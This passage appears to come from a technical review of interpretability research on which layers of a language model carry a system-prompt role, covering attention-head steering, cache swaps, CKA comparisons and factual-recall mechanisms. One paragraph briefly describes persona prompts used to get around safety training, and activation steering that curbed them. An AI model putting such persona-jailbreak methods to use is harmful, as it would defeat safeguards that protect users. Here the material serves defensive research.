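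One-word roles may also take effect unusually early. In a model that handles text and images, *Where Identity Lives* (2026) found that a person's name acted through the MLPs of layers 0 to 5, while a photograph of a face acted through layers 7 to 12, after the model had combined several parts of the image. A role that takes a paragraph to describe might similarly need more layers before the model can use it. The model can also attend to the role text repeatedly while generating a longer answer. This fits Xu's failed attempt to replace a persona text with a computed vector. The exact vector from the original run did little better, and inserting vectors at several layers did not help.

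## Evidence that attention in the middle layers carries the role

The early MLPs that Poonia and Jain identified act on the role word, and their output stays at that word's position until an attention head copies it to later positions. Another view is that this transfer is the decisive step and happens mostly in the middle layers. This view fits the finding that attention in layers 9–11 of 16 mattered for the student prompts. It also fits several experiments that change what attention heads write or what they can read.

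Such experiments also need to show which text the heads get the role from. A model that has begun its answer like a pirate can continue in that style by attending to its own last sentence instead of the role prompt. Attention would still carry the persona, but the role prompt's direct effect would have come earlier, when the model began its answer.

### Three heads that control style

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa and colleagues looked for the components that produce six traits, including evil, humorous and sycophantic. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers). For each trait, the models answered 20 questions under five system prompts that asked for the trait and five neutral ones. The trait's direction at any point in the model is the average activation over all answer tokens under the trait prompts, minus the same average under the neutral prompts.

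This direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed nearly constant through the remaining layers. To test whether these layers matter, Izawa and colleagues added the direction to the output of one attention or MLP block at a time while the model answered under a neutral prompt. GPT-4.1-mini then graded the answers for the trait. The grade rose substantially only when the direction was added at those same attention layers, except for hallucination in Qwen, where it rose at layer 19. Adding the direction to MLP outputs had very little effect.

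Each attention layer has many heads, so the team scored them separately. Let v_i be the difference between what head i adds to the residual stream under the trait prompts and under the neutral ones. A layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the layer's trait direction is v = Σ v_i. The score of head i is the dot product

s_i = v_i · v

The scores in a layer add up to v · v, the squared length of v, so each score is a head's share of the layer's total. For example, if a layer has three heads whose differences are (3, 1), (1, −3) and (0, 2), their sum v is (4, 0), and the heads score 12, 4 and 0 out of 16. The third head also changes under the role, but it scores zero because its change is at right angles to v.

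In both models, three heads scored much higher than the rest across all six traits. Steering each head alone raised the trait grades, and steering all three together usually worked better than steering any larger component. For the humorous trait in Qwen, steering the three heads could reach an average trait grade of 60.7 while the text stayed coherent (at least 80 out of 100). Under the same condition, steering the layer's whole attention output could reach 28.9, and steering the residual stream after the MLP could reach 17.8.

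Steering shows that these heads can produce a trait under a neutral prompt, but not that a role prompt acts through them. To test this, Izawa and colleagues gave Qwen a trait prompt and set the outputs of the high-scoring heads in layer 20 to zero, then also zeroed those in layers 15 and 19. The trait grade fell sharply. It hardly changed when they zeroed random heads or the high-scoring heads of layers 24 and 18. Llama showed the same pattern. Because the removals were cumulative, the full drop in Qwen reflects heads in three layers, not only the three heads in layer 20.

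The evidence on depth is less uniform. Layer 14 of Llama's 32 is in the middle third, but layer 20 of Qwen's 28 is just inside the last third. In two larger models with 48 layers each, the effect was spread over several attention layers. In Gemma-3-12B-it, these were six layers between 18 and 28, in the middle third. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they were layers 27, 32 and 39, the last of which is well into the final third.

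These tests also don't show what the heads attend to. The model generated the answers used to find the trait directions, so a humorous answer differs from a neutral one in its wording as well as in its system prompt. A head that copied the tone of the last few sentences and never attended to the role text would still get a high score. Steering it would produce jokes, and removing it would reduce them.

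### Swapping what later tokens can read

A more direct test is to change the cached keys and values, as researchers at LinkedIn did in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two personas: "Nurse Reyes", a deadpan emergency room veteran, and "Priya", a nervous, apologetic coding bootcamp graduate. Both had to answer the message "My sourdough starter died. What did I do wrong?"

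The researchers ran the model as Priya and saved its keys and values at every layer and step. They then ran it as Nurse Reyes and, after each step, replaced the keys and values in a chosen band of layers with Priya's. To see whether the answer became more like Priya's, they counted how often it used 19 words and phrases typical of her, such as "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp". They measured repetition with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

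Priya's saved cache contains the keys and values of her own answer as well as the role text, so the model could have picked up her manner from words she had already said. To control for this, the team ran both system prompts over one shared sequence of tokens and replaced the nurse's keys and values with those computed on the same tokens under Priya's prompt. The table shows both versions, with ten answers of up to 50 tokens in each cell.

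| Layers replaced (numbered 0–31) | Priya's phrases per 100 words | Type-token ratio | Same tokens: phrases | Same tokens: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.0 | 0.82 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 | 10.7 | 0.60 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 | 9.2 | 0.38 |
| all | 24.8 | 0.65 | 3.3 | 0.57 |

Replacing the early layers did not transfer the persona; the 0.3 disappears with a stricter way of counting. This is consistent with the early-MLP result because the swap came after the model had processed the prompt. By then, the early MLPs had already enriched the words describing the nurse's role, and the results were in the keys and values of the higher layers, which the early swap did not change. The null result means that what later tokens read in layers 1 to 8 is not enough to make the model sound like Priya.

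Swapping the middle layers transferred the persona with the least damage to the text. In a small follow-up with longer answers, the first 40 words after a middle-layer swap contained 16.7 of Priya's phrases per 100 words, close to the 17.5 when the model ran as Priya without a swap. Within the middle band, the upper part mattered most. Swapping only layers 9–12 gave 0.5 phrases per 100 words, compared with 5.6 for layers 13–16 and 6.2 for layers 17–20. The style heads that Izawa and colleagues found in the same model are in layer 14, so two quite different methods point to similar depths.

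Replacing the late layers also transferred many of Priya's phrases, but the text became highly repetitive. Replacing the whole cache led to passages such as "three months, three months, three months". The LinkedIn team does not identify the cause. The model may have repeated itself because the overwritten cache held the words from Priya's own run instead of those the model had just produced, leaving no record that "three months" had already appeared. If this mismatch caused the repetition, the low ratio for the late layers does not rule out that they normally help carry a role.

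The control weakens the case for the middle layers somewhat. With the same tokens under both prompts, the middle band's lead over the late band shrinks to 10.7 phrases against 9.2, a small difference for ten answers, though the middle band still produced more varied text. If the whole-cache swap had replaced everything, the model should have behaved almost exactly as it does when it runs as Priya, but it used her phrases only 3.3 times per 100 words. Either the control replaced less than the whole cache or the procedure disturbs the model in some other way, and the same problem could affect the comparison between bands.

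The experiment also used only one question and one pair of personas, which the LinkedIn team chose because they are unusually far apart in the model's activations. Most of the phrases express hesitation or apology, so a model that was merely impaired could have scored as more like Priya. Two results count against that explanation, since scrambling the positions in the nurse's own cache and replacing the early layers each produced almost none of the phrases. But the team does not claim to have controlled the persona in a way that human readers would recognise. The swap also covered the tokens of the question and answer as well as the role text, so Priya's role could have influenced the representation of "sourdough" at a lower layer, and later tokens could have picked up that influence there.

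The same team had first tried to push the model towards Priya by adding a vector to the residual stream at layer 24 or 28. By the next token, the activation had moved back by almost exactly the size of the push. The architecture provides a simpler explanation than the researchers' account of the model restoring its original state. The next token's activation at layer 28 depends on the cache of layer 28 and the layers below it. A vector added after layer 28 changes none of these, so it can influence that activation only through the word the model chooses. A persona in the cache of the lower and middle layers, by contrast, remains available to every later token.

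### Adding the persona to the task

The experiments in which Xu added a persona's shift to a task's shift also bear on attention. Each combination of persona and task needs four prompts, because either the persona or the task, or both, can be replaced by a neutral one ("a thoughtful person", or advice on a difficult decision). If h is the residual stream at a given layer and token position, then

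- the persona vector is Δ_X = h(persona only) − h(neutral);
- the task vector is Δ_Y = h(task only) − h(neutral);
- the interaction vector is h(both) − h(neutral) − Δ_X − Δ_Y.

For example, suppose h is (1, 1) for the neutral prompt, (3, 1) with the persona, (1, 4) with the task and (3.5, 3.8) with both. The persona vector is then (2, 0) and the task vector is (0, 3). Adding both to the neutral h gives a prediction of (3, 4) for the full prompt. The interaction vector is the actual h minus this prediction, or (0.5, −0.2).

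Replacing the true vector with the predicted sum removes the interaction. Xu did this at the last prompt token of Gemma-2-2B-IT, which has 26 layers, and found that replacements at later layers affected the next ten tokens more. The median KL divergence rose from almost zero at layer 6 to 0.033 at layer 10 and 1.371 at layer 18. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, it was still only 0.074 at layer 20. The pattern also held for 48 combinations of longer personas and more varied tasks, although most of the divergences were larger.

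The very low early values may have little to do with persona and task adding up. The role text was still in the prompt, so heads in layers 7 to 26 could attend to it after the substitution. If little information about the persona had reached the last prompt token by layer 6, almost any reasonable vector would have worked there. Substituting the neutral vector alone would show how much the result depends on the sum.

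Xu's other experiments give better evidence that later tokens keep using the role text. Subtracting the persona vector at layer 14 hardly reduced the use of the persona's typical words, so the persona must also have influenced the answer in another way. A stored vector also failed to replace the role text, even when Xu inserted it at nine layers from 6 to 22. Xu attributes both results to attention back to the role text during generation. Neither experiment blocked that attention at particular layers, so they support the claim about attention but don't show that it happens in the middle layers.

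A change in factual recall would also have to appear in the interaction vector. An artist persona that only added a manner of speaking would contribute much the same vector whatever the question, but if it made the model retrieve a different organelle, that effect would depend on the question. The interaction matters more at layer 18 of Gemma than at layer 10, which could mean that roles affect late recall or that the late layers are only choosing an opening word. Choosing an opening word could also produce an interaction, because a haiku by Yoda may start with a word that fits neither Yoda's advice nor an ordinary haiku. None of Xu's tasks had a factual answer that could separate these explanations.

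### Where researchers steer personas

Researchers who steer personas through the residual stream often choose similar depths. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, the same kind of trait directions used to find the style heads. Izawa and colleagues report that Chen's team tested every fourth layer and got the best results at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B (layer 16 for hallucination) and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Some agreement with the style heads is expected because the two teams shared the method, the models and the prompts for several traits. The best layer for steering also depends on how many layers remain to use the added vector, so it could be in the middle even if the model normally assembled the trait earlier or later.

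*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B (46 layers), Qwen 3 32B (64 layers) and Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers). The models answered 240 questions in each role under five system prompts. For each role, the team averaged the middle-layer residual stream over all the tokens of the answers that expressed the role. In all three models, roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant, from evaluators and reviewers, which were close to it, to bards and ghosts, which were far from it. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles.

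When Lu and colleagues pushed activations at a middle layer away from the assistant end of the axis, the models were more likely to take on an assigned role completely, for example by inventing a human name and work history. Pushing activations towards the assistant end made the models resist role prompts. A gentler version intervenes only when activations leave their normal range along the axis. Anthropic reports that this version halved harmful responses to prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training.

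These experiments show that activations at middle depth can control whether a model accepts a role. They are weak evidence that the middle is special, because the team measured roles at the middle layer by default and did not choose it by comparing depths. The axis can be computed at every layer, and its cosine similarity with the main direction of difference between roles was above 0.71 at each model's middle layer but also above 0.60 at every other layer.

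### User cues and fine-tuned behaviour

Activation patching gives a more direct reading of depth, and two recent studies used it on problems close to role prompts. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le tested how hints about a user's identity, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, change film recommendations. They copied the last prompt token's activation from a conversation with hints into a matched neutral one, one layer at a time. The score for a layer was

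1 − D(patched, hinted) / D(neutral, hinted)

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between predictions for the next token. The score is 0 if the patch achieves nothing and 1 if it reproduces the effect of the hints completely.

For each kind of hint, Yan, Wu and Le kept the ten highest-scoring layers. The size of the activation difference in those layers predicted how much the recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing a direction associated with race from a few of the best layers in Qwen3-8B lowered the share of films associated with race by about six percentage points in one setting, and by 13 points when they pushed the activations further in the opposite direction. The signal is therefore causally relevant, but it is not tightly localised, since ten layers are a quarter to a third of these 32- to 40-layer models. The study gives stronger evidence that some layers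 carry the hints more than others than that those layers are the middle ones. It also concerns what a model infers about its user, not the role the model has been given.

The fine-tuning experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* are closer to the middle-layer view, because the researchers patched different token positions separately. They trained versions of a model to mention goblins, each under a different system prompt. Some versions then mentioned goblins only under their training prompt, while others did so regardless of the prompt. The researchers replaced the trained model's activations with the original model's, either at the system prompt and the tokens that open the user's turn, or at the tokens that open the model's own turn.

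As with the models trained to cheat in the same study, patching had its largest effects in the middle layers. For versions that mentioned goblins mainly under their training prompt, patching the system prompt removed much of the behaviour, while patching the start of the model's turn did little. The version trained as a "helpful assistant", which mentioned goblins under many prompts, showed the reverse.

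This difference fits the attention view well. A patch to the system prompt at a middle layer can affect the answer only if later tokens attend to the system prompt above that layer. The versions tied to one prompt must therefore still have been attending to it above the patched layers. Patches in the late layers had less effect, so most of the information from the prompt had apparently reached later tokens by then. However, a model given a role without such training may attend to the role text at other layers.

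### What these experiments score

The evidence for attention is stronger than the evidence for an exact depth, but nearly all of it concerns manner and vocabulary. The style-head study graded traits such as humour and malice. The cache-swap experiments counted phrases such as "oh no", and Xu counted words such as "scalability" for an engineer and "symptoms" for a doctor. Lu and colleagues had a language model judge how fully an answer adopted the assigned role. The patching studies counted film titles, mentions of goblins and instances of cheating on programming tasks. A persona could change all of these without changing which facts the model retrieves.

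A factual change could easily go unnoticed in the style-head study, because GPT-4.1-mini was told to ignore correctness when grading coherence. A completely wrong answer could still score 100. Izawa and colleagues checked the grades against human judgments and found about 92% agreement, but each comparison paired a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, and the reviewers judged the trait or the coherence, not the facts. MMLU scores stayed stable under most of the steering, though that alone doesn't establish what happened to recall.

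Hallucination is the trait closest to factual recall. In Qwen, the most effective heads for it were heads 8, 9 and 11 in layer 19, while three heads in layer 20 controlled the other five traits. In Llama, one set of three heads worked for all six. The hallucination prompts told the model to invent plausible details when it did not know an answer, so a head that responds to them may control whether the model admits ignorance rather than what it can recall.

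Some answers to the sourdough question are better than others, because there are common reasons why a starter dies. The LinkedIn team counted Priya's hesitations but did not score whether her diagnosis was as good as the nurse's. A researcher could test recall more directly by swapping the caches from scientist and artist prompts that both ask about the Golgi apparatus, supplying the same opening to the answer, and measuring the probability of "Golgi" as the next word. If a middle-layer swap made the model start its free answers with "As an artist" but left that probability unchanged, those layers would be carrying the role's manner without affecting recall of the fact.

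## Evidence that the depth varies with the model and the prompt

In *Steering at the Source*, the heads that control most persona traits lay deeper in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B. If such differences are common, roles may have no fixed depth, and the studies that point to early, middle or late layers could each be right about the models and prompts they used. In the broadest test of this idea, *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 17 instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters the same 100 queries under 20 system prompts in five categories. They conclude that the explanation that fits best is that the affected layers depend on the model and the instruction. The alternatives they considered were that a system prompt changes only the layers at the two ends of a model, or that it changes all layers about equally.

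### How CKA compares two prompts

The study's main measure is CKA (Centered Kernel Alignment), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of activations are arranged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. For one query and one layer, let X hold the activations without a system prompt, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, and let Y hold the activations with one. The rows have to match, so the comparison presumably covers only tokens that occur in both runs, such as those of the query. After subtracting each column's mean,

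CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if tokens that are close together or far apart without the prompt are also close together or far apart with it.

If four tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a role doubles only the first coordinate, CKA is 20/(√8 × √68), or about 0.86. If the role instead doubles both coordinates, rotates all four vectors by the same angle or adds (5, 5) to each of them, CKA stays at 1. CKA therefore doesn't detect a shift shared by all the tokens. Small changes also barely affect it, because its distance from 1 grows roughly with the square of the change, as Usama and Chang show.

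Usama and Chang average the score over the 100 queries and count a layer as changed if the average is below 0.95. A prompt's "penetration" is the share of layers it changes. The queries included factual recall, reasoning and creative writing. Because the score is averaged across all of them, penetration can't show whether a role affects recall more than other tasks.

### Differences between models and between roles

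Persona prompts changed an average of 50.3% of the layers in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. The table lists the models for which Usama and Chang report a separate persona figure.

| Model | Layers | Changed by personas | Changed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 | 31.2% | 18.8% |
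| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 32.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80 | 33.0% | 20.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B (Llama 3.1 family) | 32 | 78.1% | 59.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 80 | 81.5% | 64.2% |

The two largest models have 80 layers each, but personas changed about 65 layers in LLaMA and 26 in Qwen. The trend with size is less certain than this gap between families, because Usama and Chang define overall penetration in two ways and may have calculated it differently for the smaller and larger models. The figures for the 14 smaller models correspond to whole numbers of layers (one of 28 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for example), but those for the three largest do not.

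Personas also differed from one another. Averaged over the 14 smaller models, the penetration of the four persona prompts was:

- 61.2% for a Shakespearean actor, told to respond in iambic pentameter;
- 54.5% for an expert Python programmer, told to write only code;
- 47.8% for "a grumpy old man who hates technology";
- 36.2% for a kindergarten teacher, told to explain everything simply.

Usama and Chang suggest that a prompt changes more layers the further it moves the model from its usual style. But three of the four role prompts also give an explicit instruction about style or format, and format instructions without a role, such as asking for bullet points, changed 44.5% of layers. Such instructions may explain part of the persona effect, but they cannot explain all of it, because the grumpy old man prompt contains none.

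The study classes plain job roles as domain prompts rather than as personas. It tested four: "You are a physics professor at MIT" and similar prompts for a cardiologist, a constitutional lawyer and a chef. These changed 26.2% of layers on average, about half the persona figure, but the result varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points. The domain prompts are the closest match to the "scientist" and "physicist" prompts in the neuron study, so 26.2% is the more relevant figure for the late-layer view.

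Safety instructions were slightly longer on average than personas but changed only 7.3% of layers, so length does not explain why personas rank so high. Minimal prompts such as "You are an AI" changed 4.9%, which suggests that adding a short system prompt does not by itself change most layers.

### Where the arrangement changes fastest

Usama and Chang also looked for where in each model CKA falls most steeply from one layer to the next. In Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, the steepest drop is in the first 6% of the model's depth, or roughly the first two of 32 layers. In Phi-3.5, Gemma-2, OLMo-2 and the Qwen models below 72B, it is in the last 6%.

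The steepest fall may not account for most of the change. In OLMo-2-7B it comes at the end, but 22 of the 32 layers score below 0.95, so the prompts had already changed the arrangement in much of the network. A late fall could also come from differences in the opening words that the last layers produce.

A role can also have high penetration while acting at only a few layers, because the difference it creates can persist in later layers. A role that rearranged the tokens only at layer 8 of 32 could still have a penetration of 78% if the difference lasted through the final layer. Personas could therefore enter LLaMA-3.1-70B through a few early layers even though most of its layers look different.

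### Carrying a role and being reorganised by it

A layer can contain information about a role without much change in CKA. For the 14 smaller models, Usama and Chang subtracted the activation without a system prompt from the activation with one, then trained a probe on the difference to identify the prompt's category. Accuracy was above 85% at every layer and averaged 97.8%, where chance was 21%. CKA fell only in some layers. They call this encoding without restructuring, meaning the model carries the information at every depth but rearranges its representation of the query only at certain depths.

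Adding the same vector to every token at a layer would leave CKA there at 1, even though a probe could identify the vector perfectly. Researchers steer personas by adding vectors in much this way, which can change the model's behaviour considerably. So a high CKA score doesn't show that a role has no effect on the model, and the measurements don't fully support Usama and Chang's distinction between a prompt that is "seen" and one that is "acted upon".

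The probe result also comes from only 19 prompts, and Usama and Chang do not report testing the probe on prompts it had not seen in training. The probe could have learned to recognise the Shakespearean actor and the kindergarten teacher separately, without finding anything that personas have in common. Training on three personas and testing on the fourth would show whether it had found a shared feature.

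Experiments with occupational roles show more directly that a model can represent a role in a way that has little influence on its answers. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) computed vectors for six roles, including a corporate lawyer and a law professor, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers). Each vector was the average difference between activations under a role prompt and under the default prompt, on the same 90 questions. They repeated this 30 times per role, and in both models every resulting vector was closest to the average vector for its own role.

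Adding the vectors while the model answered without a role prompt worked much better in Qwen than in Llama. In Qwen, adding them at layers 19 to 21 raised the share of coherent answers fully in role from 9.3% to 32.0%. The best gain in Llama was 7 points, at layer 12, and it disappeared when the model chose its words with some randomness. In a wider search, none of 103 combinations of layer and strength raised Llama's average role score, while 37 of 70 raised Qwen's. A vector for answering in French also failed in Llama, so the problem was not specific to roles. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues note that Chen's team had steered the same Llama model with a different procedure, so the failure may be partly due to their own method.

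Whether the two models look alike depends on the measure. The roles were easiest to tell apart in the last third of both models, in layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and layers 23 to 27 of 32 in Llama. But the layers chosen for steering were about 70% of the way through Qwen and less than 40% of the way through Llama, at layer 12. The style heads were also relatively deeper in Qwen than in Llama, although steering was weak in Llama, which makes layer 12 an uncertain guide to depth.

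As measured by CKA, system prompts changed only 17.9% of the layers in Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the lowest figures in the study by Usama and Chang. But at the layers used for steering, the vectors for the corporate lawyer and the law professor were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen, compared with 37 in Llama, and Qwen responded far better to steering, so a low share of changed layers does not mean that a model represents roles weakly.

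### How secure the CKA differences are

The cut-off of 0.95 is reasonable, although Usama and Chang overstate how far it lies from the noise. To estimate noise, they compared two halves of the data under identical prompts and found an average CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They write that the cut-off is about 300 standard deviations below this average, but by their own figures it is (0.997 − 0.95)/0.003, or about 16. That is still well outside the noise, and the ranking of models hardly changed with other cut-offs. The percentages did change, with the highest overall penetration ranging from 54.5% at a cut-off of 0.90 to 81.8% at 0.99.

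A more serious problem is that ordinary CKA is biased upwards when the matrices have many more columns than rows. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) approximate the score for unrelated random data, which is P/(P + N + 1) when both matrices have N rows and P columns. For a query of 30 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is 0.99, well above the cut-off. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the bias should be smaller, and the many scores below 0.95 show that it doesn't hide every difference. But Usama and Chang use the uncorrected formula, so they probably underestimate penetration, and by different amounts in different models.

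A few extremely large activations can also distort the score. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5. CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models but 0.81 to 0.82 for versions with random weights. He attributes this implausible result to a few very large activations. A measure based only on which vectors are nearest neighbours rated the trained models as more alike than the random ones. Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of vectors to fit another, was distorted in the same way as CKA. Usama and Chang cite the close agreement between CKA and Procrustes as a sign of robustness, but that agreement is weak evidence against a distortion that affects both measures.

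These large activations might help explain why the steepest change comes at the very start or end. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that they usually appear abruptly in the first few layers and fade in the last few. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. If a system prompt contains a full stop, the second large activation would occur there instead of at a token in the query, and CKA could drop suddenly for a reason unrelated to the role. Nobody appears to have tested this for role prompts.

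Comparisons between model families also depend on what "no system prompt" means. Hu and colleagues list a default system prompt for Qwen2.5-7B, describing the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant, but none for Mistral-7B. (They also list one for Llama-3.1-8B, where Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found only a date.) Usama and Chang used each model's official template. If their Qwen baseline included the default prompt, a persona replaced one role with another in Qwen but added a role in Mistral, which might explain some of Qwen's low penetration. Usama and Chang acknowledge that templates confound comparisons between models. Comparisons between prompts within one model are more reliable because the template, vector size and baseline stay the same.

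The choice of measure can also create or hide variation. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) compared activations at the last prompt token under different task instructions, such as naming a text's topic or its emotion, in three language models and three models that also process images. Total change grew almost steadily with depth in all six. Much of it consisted of shifts, rotations and uniform scaling, which CKA ignores. The models differed in how much each kind of change contributed, and at what depth. The study tested task instructions and not roles, but the result suggests that total distance could grow with depth in models with quite different CKA profiles.

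### What the patching check tested

Usama and Chang used activation patching to check whether the layers with low CKA matter for the output. They ran each model with a system prompt on ten coding queries, such as writing a function to reverse a string, and replaced the activations in either the five layers with the lowest CKA or the five with the highest with those from a run without the system prompt. They then measured the share of output lines that looked like code, judged by indentation, brackets and keywords. In 16 of the 17 models, patching the low-CKA layers changed this share by at least 0.01 more than patching the high-CKA layers. In the three largest models, the changes were above 0.42 for the low-CKA layers and below 0.03 for the high-CKA layers.

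This check provides little evidence about roles and none about facts. A model could pass because patching stopped it from writing JSON or, since a change in either direction counted, because patching damaged the text. The comparison also favours the low-CKA layers. Swapping activations that are nearly identical in the two runs can hardly have any effect, so the result was to be expected even if the role had entered the model elsewhere.

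Usama and Chang also report that models with higher penetration gave more varied answers across the 20 prompts (rank correlation 0.76). They measured variety by how little the wording overlapped, so two answers that both name the Golgi apparatus would count as very different if one were in iambic pentameter.

Researchers can't tell from a low CKA score what changed. If the representations of the query's tokens are rearranged, the model may be interpreting a word differently, retrieving a different fact or preparing to answer in a different style. Murphy and colleagues also cite work by Davari's team, who changed CKA scores at will without altering what a network does.

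Even with these reservations, the results are a problem for any general claim based on one model. With the same prompts and method, the sharpest change was in about the first two layers of Mistral-7B but in the last two of OLMo-2-7B. The neuron result of Kang and colleagues comes from Llama-3-8B alone, and much of the patching and cache-swap evidence comes from one to three small models. Such results can show what happens in those models under those prompts, but Qwen-2.5-72B might respond differently, and so might those models when the role changes from a physics professor to a Shakespearean actor.

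## Whether late layers are where facts are retrieved

The late-layer view of Kang and colleagues depends on models retrieving facts in their late layers. If retrieval happens elsewhere, a role prompt could change the late layers considerably without changing the facts retrieved.

Research on recall mostly uses prompts that stop just before a fact, such as "The capital of France is". France is the subject, and Paris is the attribute that the prompt asks for. In the standard account, the model gets from one to the other in four steps:

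1. In the first few layers, the model joins the pieces of a split name at the name's last token. "France" is usually a single token, but Llama-2-7B splits "Hawaii" into "Hawai" and "i".
2. In the early and middle layers, MLPs at that token add what the model has learned about the subject. For France, this might include Paris, wine and the euro.
3. In the middle and later layers, attention at the last prompt token, "is", picks out the attribute that fits the question.
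4. The final layers turn that attribute into the next word of the output.

Retrieval covers both the second and the third step, which happen at different tokens and mostly at different depths.

### From the subject to the answer

The link between late layers and knowledge comes partly from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). The researchers sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model and had graduate students label the 25 text fragments that most activated each neuron. In layers 1 to 9, the fragments mostly shared surface features, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. But the study did not test which layers a model needs to complete a factual sentence.

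Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran such a test on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They added noise to the subject's embeddings in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored activations from a run without noise. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs up to 1.6. Restoring activations in the last layers at the last prompt token also helped recover the answer, and attention mattered more there. Meng and colleagues call this late site "unsurprising" because it comes immediately before the prediction. They place the earlier site in the middle layers,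 though layer 15 is only about a third of the way through the model.

Part of that first peak may come from combining the tokens of the name. Restoring only the last token of "Space Needle" at the start of the model leaves "Space" disturbed, but by layer 15 the last token's clean vector also contains information from "Space". However, when Meng and colleagues kept the MLP outputs at that token disturbed, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers still did. The MLPs in between therefore do necessary processing on the name. How much they contribute is less certain, because Zhang and Nanda found that noise exaggerates MLP effects in this model.

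Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts by editing a single MLP. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the MLP's output matrix W as a lookup table. A key k represents the subject, and Wk is the value that the table returns. To make k return a new value v, ROME sets

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. For a simple case, let C and W both be the 2×2 identity matrix. The key (1, 0), for the Space Needle, then returns (1, 0), for Seattle. To make it return (0, 1), for Paris, Λ must be (−1, 1), which gives Ŵ the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The Space Needle now returns Paris, and the key (0, 1), for the Eiffel Tower, still returns Paris as before.

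On a test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time after editing with ROME, up from 22.2%. This is weaker evidence about location than it seems, because ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%. Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that edits can change a fact even when made outside the places that tracing identifies. The ROME results show that an MLP acting on the subject can supply a fact, but not that the model normally stores the fact only there.

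Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the attribute reaches the end of the prompt in GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. They blocked the last token's attention to the subject over a band of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers. Information about what is being asked therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

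Geva and colleagues applied early exit to the subject's vector to see what it contains, and counted how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related words rose with depth to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that token cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. Removing ten MLPs probably also interferes with recognising the name, so some of the 88% drop may not be lost knowledge.

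At the last token, attention layers usually selected the answer. In 68.2% of prompts, the top word in at least one attention layer's output was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. Before this step, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was not just copying the most prominent word. In GPT-2 XL, in 30% of the cases where attention selected the answer, the weights of an attention head linked the subject to the answer, and most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45 of 48.

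In the standard account, these heads are the best support for the idea that late layers contribute knowledge. But Kang and colleagues measured MLP neurons, so their curve could reflect a change in these heads only if that change affected later MLPs.

### Newer models and a late site in Qwen3

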